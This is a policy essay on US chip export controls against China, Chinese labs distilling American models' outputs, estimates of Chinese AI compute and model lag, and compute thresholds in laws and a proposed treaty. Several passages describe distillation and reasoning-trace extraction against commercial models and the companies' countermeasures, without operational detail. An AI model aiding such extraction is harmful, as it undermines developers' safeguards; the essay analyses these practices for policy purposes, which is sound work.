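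DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its Nature paper. It said it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but that V3 might have learned from them indirectly because the web pages DeepSeek collected contained many answers generated by those models. Z.AI, another of the six, did not immediately respond when reporters asked about delays to its next model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

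The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls it a crude measure and notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem in itself. A small number can also produce a large gain. Stanford researchers showed in 2025 that training an open Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might therefore have mattered, particularly since Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude in some of them to grade its own model during training.

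Anthropic, which competes with these developers and supports export controls, argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. A rough calculation suggests that the distillation step does not. If the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to about 300 billion tokens. Training a model of LongCat's size on them once would take about 9 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of LongCat's total. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $4.5 million. Anthropic's argument applies better to building the student model, which must already be capable before it can learn much from those answers.

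If the allegations are broadly right, though, they weaken a common argument against chip controls. Critics cite strong Chinese models as evidence that developers don't need the best chips, but some of those developers may have made up for having fewer chips partly through regular access to American models.

### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI began showing customers only a summary of its models' detailed reasoning in 2024, and Anthropic began summarising Claude's in 2025. In 2026 both companies made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers. Student models can still learn something from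 summaries, so hiding the reasoning makes access less useful for training them, but not useless.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also bans thousands of accounts in a typical week, and sometimes tens of thousands. The companies produced all these figures themselves. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and OpenAI chose the attackers in its test.

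There are early signs that safeguards against distillation are having an effect. Z.AI delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, and one of The Business Times' anonymous sources said the safeguards were partly responsible. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report that DeepSeek researchers expected their lag behind the best American models to grow from three to six months to nine months if distillation became impossible. That would be a significant setback, but DeepSeek would still be competitive.

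Restrictions also burden legitimate customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Western researchers were the fiercest critics of restrictions aimed at Chinese laboratories in June, and that Anthropic partly gave way. O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong.

So far, most of these limits are company policy. The new rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) covers remote use of advanced chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress to legislate against distillation.

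### Access to outputs as a chokepoint

Few developers have models at the frontier, so access to those models' answers looks like a chokepoint. It differs from chips in several ways.

| | Advanced chips | Outputs of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One maker of EUV machines and one dominant foundry | A few developers at the frontier, many more below it |
| Copying | Requires a chip factory | Anyone who has the text can copy it |
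| Detection | Large sites are visible, but individual chips are easy to hide | The supplier sees every request, but many look like ordinary use |
| Withdrawal | Delivered chips keep working | The supplier can close an account at once, but the student keeps what it has learned |

Model suppliers see every request, which gives them an advantage over chipmakers, who rarely know what their customers compute. But one collection of good answers can train any number of student models, whereas a smuggler has to steal or buy each chip separately. Developers can also get models' answers from web pages without ever opening an account, as DeepSeek said had happened with V3.

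The number of suppliers depends on what the follower wants. If it wants to learn from the best model available, it needs one of perhaps three or four companies, which could plausibly refuse together. If it only wants to reach a fixed level of capability, it can learn from any model at or above that level. Blocking it would then mean restricting every such model, and their number grows as more developers catch up. Controls on outputs, like those on chips, are therefore better at protecting a lead than at keeping a particular capability out of reach.

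### Open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control access to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account, see its full output probabilities, and train another model on as many of its answers as their chips can generate. They can also skip most of the cost of pretraining by starting from the model itself, as the Stanford researchers did with an open Qwen model.

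Frontier developers mostly keep their best models closed, but they have released weaker ones. The American agencies' advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Banning accounts could not have prevented this, and OpenAI had published the model under a licence that permits very broad use. Restricting access to closed models cannot stop other developers from distilling capabilities that an open model already has.

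The United States could discourage its own companies from releasing weights, but Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. Anthropic warns that these releases can pass on what the developers took from American models, so a small group with no access to Claude could still learn from it indirectly. But if Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as the agencies say, cutting it off should also slow the open models and everyone who builds on them.

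## What the chip controls on China show

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. This is the most direct test of the critics' objection, but it is a poor experiment because Washington changed the rules almost every year, enforced them weakly, and at times let China buy chips it had earlier withheld. There is also no way to observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. But analysts have estimated where Chinese developers got their compute, and these estimates help show whether the developers found another route or kept relying on American chips.

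### How the rules changed

Until 2022, American controls mainly targeted chipmaking machines and individual companies, such as Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its restricted list in 2019. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, dates the first controls on all chips above a certain performance level to October 2022. The Commerce Department said China was using such chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and abuse human rights.

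The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that exchanged data more slowly but did AI arithmetic almost as fast. In October 2023 the department began to judge chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it was poor at training and good at inference. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The department then required a licence for them too, citing the risk that they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

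The Biden administration tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 but never enforced, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped what most countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it considered bureaucratic and harmful to relations with friendly countries.

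The new administration then let H20 sales resume in July 2025, and in December it agreed to license the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. It put a 25% tariff on the chips and argued that sales would support American jobs and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order H200s, and could then order them only for certain institutions and purposes.

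The rule of November 2026 deals mainly with renting. Until then, Chinese companies could generally use restricted chips lawfully in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The department argues that rented chips can train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons design and cyber-espionage. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, which it considers less of a threat.

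The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, although American-owned companies there are largely exempt. It also gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to convince a foreign foundry that their chip falls outside the controls. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule came at a time of worldwide attention to chip diversion, when observers expected Congress to examine the administration's record closely.

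### Compute owned and compute available

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually based on arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which covers sales up to the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had fallen over time. This count includes Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD lawfully sold to China, but excludes smuggled and rented chips.

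The count is much higher when it includes them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Counting only what Chinese companies owned on paper would therefore make the controls look more than twice as effective as they were.

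Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The amount roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public account for nearly 300,000.

Smuggling seems to have continued in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of it in public trade statistics for that year. The customs category also includes unrestricted servers, so they infer the figure partly from average server prices. A more cautious analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia alone.

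Chinese developers can rent compute through the cloud without smuggling chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 were available to commercial customers. Renting a tenth of those 9 million would give Chinese developers more compute than Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

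### Chips made in China

Chinese production has grown quickly from a low base. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese buyers lawfully received about a million Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025.

But Chinese production is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide output, and may be losing ground. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still found that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. Those figures imply that Nvidia's output would grow more than twelvefold in two years, while Huawei's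 grew fivefold. Similarly, Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

The comparison with Nvidia is harsh on Huawei, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and Huawei mainly supplies China. Huawei could make enough chips for a Beijing developer's next model even with a tiny share of world output. But a falling share is a bad sign for a country trying to keep up with the leader.

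### How far Chinese models trail

China has done much better with models than with chips, and models matter more. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o4-mini reached 144.9.

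The US government gets a similar answer. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. It then looks for when American models reached V4 Pro's score. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

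DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a lag of only two months. The results below, all from CAISI, show how that could happen.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
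| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on well-known tests but falls well behind on tests that developers can't see in advance or seldom report. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results.

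The performance gap between US and Chinese models can look very small, depending on how it is measured. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. But a percentage gap shrinks when both sides approach the top of a scale, even if the leader is still pulling away on harder tasks. Chip controls are supposed to delay China, so it is better to measure the gap in months.

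Chinese models may have come closer to the frontier during 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That figure doesn't compare countries, though many of those open models are Chinese.

Reports from November point the other way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers gave the same figure for the lag if distillation became impossible, so the two forecasts are probably not independent. A nine-month lag would still be well within the range that Epoch measured for 2023 to 2025.

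### Bypass or leakage?

A lag of seven or eight months is short for a country with an eighth of the world's compute. Critics are right to take it as proof that China found a way around the controls only if the progress came from bypass rather than leakage, which stricter controls could have reduced.

The estimates above allow a rough breakdown of China's compute by source. According to Epoch AI, publicly alleged smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents equals about a quarter of what China made itself or imported legally. Domestic production and legal imports therefore came to about 1.2 million, including about 220,000 from H20s. Subtracting the 1.2 million and the smuggled chips from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 900,000 for rented chips, or 32%, close to the 30% that Kok and colleagues reported.

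| Source of compute | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Bypass or leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | about 900,000 | Leakage |
| Smuggled chips | about 660,000 | Leakage |
| H20s bought lawfully | about 220,000 | Leakage that the rules allowed |
| Chinese chips, plus other lawful imports | about 1 million | Partly bypass |

Chinese chips therefore supplied at most about 35% of the compute that Chinese developers could use, and less after subtracting the H800s and AMD chips in the last row. If the true total were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, the maximum share would be a little over half. Some of the Chinese chips also contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so not all of this compute bypassed the chokepoints.

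"Leakage" is an awkward word for lawful sales, because the government that imposed the control chose to permit them. Like smuggled chips, though, these sales don't support the objection that there are many independent routes to advanced AI, because a developer that trains on an H20 or H200 has not shown that it can do without Nvidia.

Chips are only part of what Chinese developers took from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled compute, espionage and returning staff, and practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning. It also includes distillation, which AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes as a way to offset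 the chip curbs. The distinction matters to tilmanr and Schaeffer because, if American companies slowed down for safety's sake, a follower that depends on American inputs would slow down too, at least partly, while a homegrown rival could overtake them.

Better algorithms are the hardest item to classify, but they amount to a partial bypass because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. DeepSeek is the example critics cite most often.

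### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses the company as its main example. It credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced chips, and concludes that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them.

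DeepSeek's own account of V3 supports part of this. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 had slow connections to other chips, so the engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. This got around the restriction imposed by the 2022 rule, but that restriction was narrow, and the H800 was otherwise nearly as good as the best American chip of its day. Nvidia designed it, TSMC made it, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. DeepSeek could also draw on about 10,000 older Nvidia A100s that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought before the controls began.

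DeepSeek did save compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, took about 100 times as many and scored only two points higher on Epoch AI's index than the March 2025 version of V3. American developers could be just as economical. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and scored three points higher than V3. DeepSeek had shown that a good model needed less compute than most people assumed, which weakens a control over any fixed level of capability, but it had not found a method that only a company short of chips could use.

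DeepSeek has blamed a shortage of compute for other problems besides the limits on its V4-Pro service. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that chip bans were the company's problem and that money never had been. The December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. Chinese executives have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, for instance when they want state support, but a company has little to gain from admitting in a technical report that its model has narrower knowledge than its rivals' models.

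The source of DeepSeek's more recent chips is disputed. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest at the time. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for this. If the report is right, DeepSeek moved from lawful chips to leakage as the rules tightened, and is only now trying a hardware bypass with its order from Huawei.

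### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By that count, K3 was close to the best American models.

A government test of one dangerous skill showed a larger gap. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared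 with six or seven for the best American models. A government that wanted to preserve a lead could be fairly satisfied with these results, but not one that wanted to keep this ability out of reach, especially since Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days.

Kimi's hardware history resembles DeepSeek's. In an online question session in November 2025, Moonshot staff said that they trained the K2 models, K3's predecessors, on H800s, and that American rivals had more and better chips. Moonshot is also among the companies that American firms and agencies accuse of distillation. The test depends heavily on whether K3 itself ran on old H800s, rented chips or Chinese ones, which benchmark scores can't show.

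The clearest case of a developer bypassing the hardware chokepoint is still Meituan's LongCat 2.0, whose training run was small by frontier standards. On the evidence so far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier mainly by using American chips efficiently and learning from American models. Chinese chips have contributed less, but their role is growing.

### Other explanations

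Several things besides the controls affected these results. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 rules. The state set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then raised about 204 billion for a second round in 2019 and 344 billion for a third in 2024. Funding grew faster after the controls, but it was already growing before them. Huawei had its own reason to develop chips from 2019, when the United States put it on the restricted list. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats China's open models as part of a national strategy for industrial dominance. That strategy gives developers reasons to publish good models regardless of any chip shortage.

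Money is another explanation for the compute gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without controls, a company that spends about a quarter as much would buy far fewer chips. American spending also rose sharply after 2022 for reasons unrelated to the controls, so the gap would probably have widened anyway.

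Beijing has also reduced its own supply of chips. After Washington lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted H20 imports, and it has pressed data centres to use domestic chips. Chinese policy therefore caused some of the fall in Nvidia's sales in China. The two sides disagree about whether that policy is itself a response to the controls.

The controls deserve less blame for speeding up China's chip industry if China would have built it up anyway, and less credit for Chinese companies' lag if a lack of money would have held them back anyway. The developers' complaints about chips help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money, and Liang said DeepSeek was short of chips rather than money.

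### The case that controls bind when enforced

Supporters of the controls can argue that nobody has yet tried them properly. For most of the period, Chinese developers could buy weakened chips lawfully, rent unrestricted ones abroad and buy smuggled ones. By the estimates above, about two-thirds of their compute came from American-designed chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a sign that Chinese substitutes were much worse. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, warns that China could catch up using American compute if Washington leaves these channels open.

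On this reading, the short lag reflects how much leaked and is little evidence of what a tighter control would do. Events in the first weeks after the November rule fit that view. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Tencent warned of delays to its next model, and Z.AI postponed a model.

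The argument is hard to test because its supporters can attribute any Chinese progress to leakage and any slowdown to the controls. They should therefore say what would count against it. One such result would be a Chinese model within a few months of the frontier, trained on Chinese chips without distillation, after rentals and smuggling had fallen sharply. No model like this exists yet, but if one appears in 2027 or 2028, supporters should concede the point.

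### The case that controls speed up self-reliance

Critics reply that the controls, unlike state subsidies, gave Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers with no better choice. Before 2022 Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia because its chips were faster and its software worked, so domestic makers lacked demanding customers who would find their chips' faults, and could not easily improve. China Telecom and Meituan have since put thousands of Chinese chips through long training runs, and the engineers have learned to fix what breaks. That experience will stay in China even if Washington lifts every restriction.

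Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market, which it once dominated. The German broadcaster DW (2026) says China has gone from being up to five years behind to a few months behind. It attributes part of this to Chinese firms that built on "good enough" technology when they couldn't get the best. Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor that American officials had not expected. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, concludes that the United States should keep China dependent by selling to it.

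But demand alone does not create capacity. The main things SMIC and the Chinese memory makers lack are foreign machines and skill, which the controls also restrict. The controls have clearly made Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips, but so far the extra production has replaced only part of the supply they lost. Dependence is also doubtful leverage when the buyer is trying to end it. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 purchases suggest that it would not let Chinese companies come to rely on American chips again.

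### Two policies up to 2030

Both arguments are about how much China will produce under different American policies. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, quantifies this. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In Rhodium's transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The strict scenario doubles the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times.

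| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The lag formula from the beginning, *d* × log₂(*r*), converts these ratios into time. If compute doubles every six months, a sevenfold gap means a lag of about 17 months, and a twelvefold gap means about 22. At a roughly sixfold gap, the formula gives about 16 months, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven or eight. Copied methods and distillation shorten the lag, and American compute is spread over many companies, so the formula is better for comparing policies than for predicting the lag. By 2030, strict enforcement would add about 11 months to the lag if Chinese production grows slowly and about four if it grows fast.

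Those differences assume that American policy doesn't affect Chinese production. Critics think it does. If they are entirely right, strict enforcement causes fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional policy causes slow growth. Even then, strict enforcement produces a larger gap in 2027 than the transactional policy does, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either.

This is a stronger result for supporters than the fall from 17 to 5 suggests, but it depends on Rhodium's figures. Strict enforcement could provoke a faster build-up than in Rhodium's optimistic case, and a Chinese industry that had caught up in 2030 might do better afterwards than one that still relied on American suppliers. Strict enforcement also costs American companies revenue and risks Chinese retaliation, and a ratio of compute measures neither.

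How much 2027 matters depends on what AI systems can do by then. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or only a gradual one. Anthropic and others who expect a decisive advantage think the United States has a short time in which its compute lead matters most. They also argue that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and his allies expect ordinary, gradual progress, in which case four extra years of sales and influence could be worth more than a larger gap in one year.

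Chinese production makes the biggest difference in the strict scenario, so controls on chipmaking machines and memory may matter more by 2030 than controls on finished chips. Deccan Chronicle reported in late November that Washington was considering further curbs on both. Rhodium doubts that the administration will commit to either policy and thinks a muddled middle path is most likely, partly because of fear of retaliation. It expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. Data centres that served Chinese customers before the November rule have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so there are no figures yet on what happens to Chinese models when the rental channel closes.

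## How long a chokepoint lasts and what it can be used for

A control's durability is how long it keeps imposing a delay or cost large enough for its purpose, so nobody can judge it without first choosing the purpose. A control that widens the compute gap until 2030 may last long enough for one purpose and be useless for another. American officials have seldom been clear about the purpose of their controls. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the export controls.

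### Three purposes

An export control meant to keep a country's AI developers ahead of a rival's can survive many failures. The rival may train a strong model on smuggled chips or find a more efficient method and still be behind a year later, because the leader has also advanced. To defeat the control, the rival needs compute that grows at least as fast as the leader's, generation after generation. For China, that means making its own advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory in volume. A single success would be enough only if it changed the whole contest, such as stealing a model that could do AI research by itself.

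Some supporters of export controls want a lead across the whole economy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their aim as denying China the benefits of using AI everywhere. Using AI that widely takes far more chips than one training run, so China would find this version of the control hardest to escape. But the paper also points out that if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, export controls are unlikely to keep a rival from getting it.

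A government may instead want to see who is training the largest models so that it can test them or require safety measures, which it can do without denying anyone chips. This fails if developers split a training run among many small sites or cloud companies, or find a method that needs so few operations that the model no longer counts as large. One hidden run does little harm to a law aimed at the biggest companies, but it could wreck a treaty in which each side stops only because the other has stopped.

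The hardest use of a chokepoint is to keep everyone in the world from passing a set level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It fails if even one developer succeeds, whether through a better algorithm, distillation, old chips or stolen weights. The critic's formula for independent routes applies fully here. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of evading a ban, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that restricting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

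Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more invasive and less effective.

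### Thresholds in law and in a proposed treaty

Lawmakers already use training compute to pick out the models that need attention.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model |
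| Proposed treaty | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Proposed treaty | More than 10²⁴ operations | Training is illegal |
| Proposed treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the European threshold, and *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to report a model that has passed it or is going to. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The law may even cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

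California's threshold includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law forbids large training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

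*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would go much further, with the United States and China leading a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty's ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3 and LongCat 2.0. Its limit of 16 chips is consistent with its other two limits, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, 16 chips would take about three weeks to reach the lower limit and nearly six years to reach the higher one.

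The right way to update a threshold depends on its purpose. If leading developers double their training compute every six months, a threshold of 10²⁵ set in 2023 should have risen to about 6 × 10²⁶ by 2026 to keep its place relative to the frontier. A threshold meant to mark a fixed capability should have fallen over the same period, to about 4 × 10²³ if algorithms improved 3× a year. This is probably one reason treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws, a pattern noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

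The European threshold has not changed. The Commission must amend it when necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to a change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year to keep them in line with the frontier. The state's lawmakers also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

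Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that European, American and British authorities have all relied on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A developer could also stay below a compute threshold by distilling a larger model or dividing a training run among data centres. Switching to Chinese chips would not help a developer avoid the threshold, because the laws that set these thresholds count operations on any chip.

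### Turning a compute gap into time

Under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects the United States to have 12 times China's compute in 2027. Suppose that American models and methods then stood still, that China added no chips, and that better algorithms alone had to make up the difference. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, offsetting a gap of *r* takes

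years = log(*r*) / log(*g*).

For a 12-fold gap that is about 2.3 years at 3× a year and 1.1 years at 10×.

In reality both sides add chips and improve their algorithms. If compute also grows by a factor of *c* each year, and both sides use the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's past level of capability after

lag = log(*r*) / log(*g* × *c*) years.

The table assumes that compute, where it grows, doubles every six months, so that *c* is 4.

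| What improves | Sixfold gap | 12-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 16 months | 22 months |
| Algorithms only, 3× a year | 20 months | 27 months |
| Algorithms only, 10× a year | 9 months | 13 months |
| Both, algorithms at 3× | 9 months | 12 months |
| Both, algorithms at 10× | 6 months | 8 months |

Rhodium expects roughly a sixfold gap without stricter enforcement. Chinese models have trailed by seven or eight months on average, which falls between the last two rows of that column. Growth in compute alone would imply a lag of 16 months, but including algorithmic progress in the formula explains much of the difference.

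The close match is partly luck, because the formula still leaves out distillation and the division of American compute among many companies, both of which shorten the lag. Secret methods and methods that work best at large scale lengthen it. Leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models understate their lead.

Under the formula, stricter enforcement appears to add little time. Doubling the gap from sixfold to 12-fold adds six months if only compute grows, but two or three months if algorithms also improve. Whether so short a delay justifies stricter enforcement depends on how a government uses it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they would probably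 have a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett also co-wrote the treaty and works at the same institute as Scher, so the two papers represent one school of thought.

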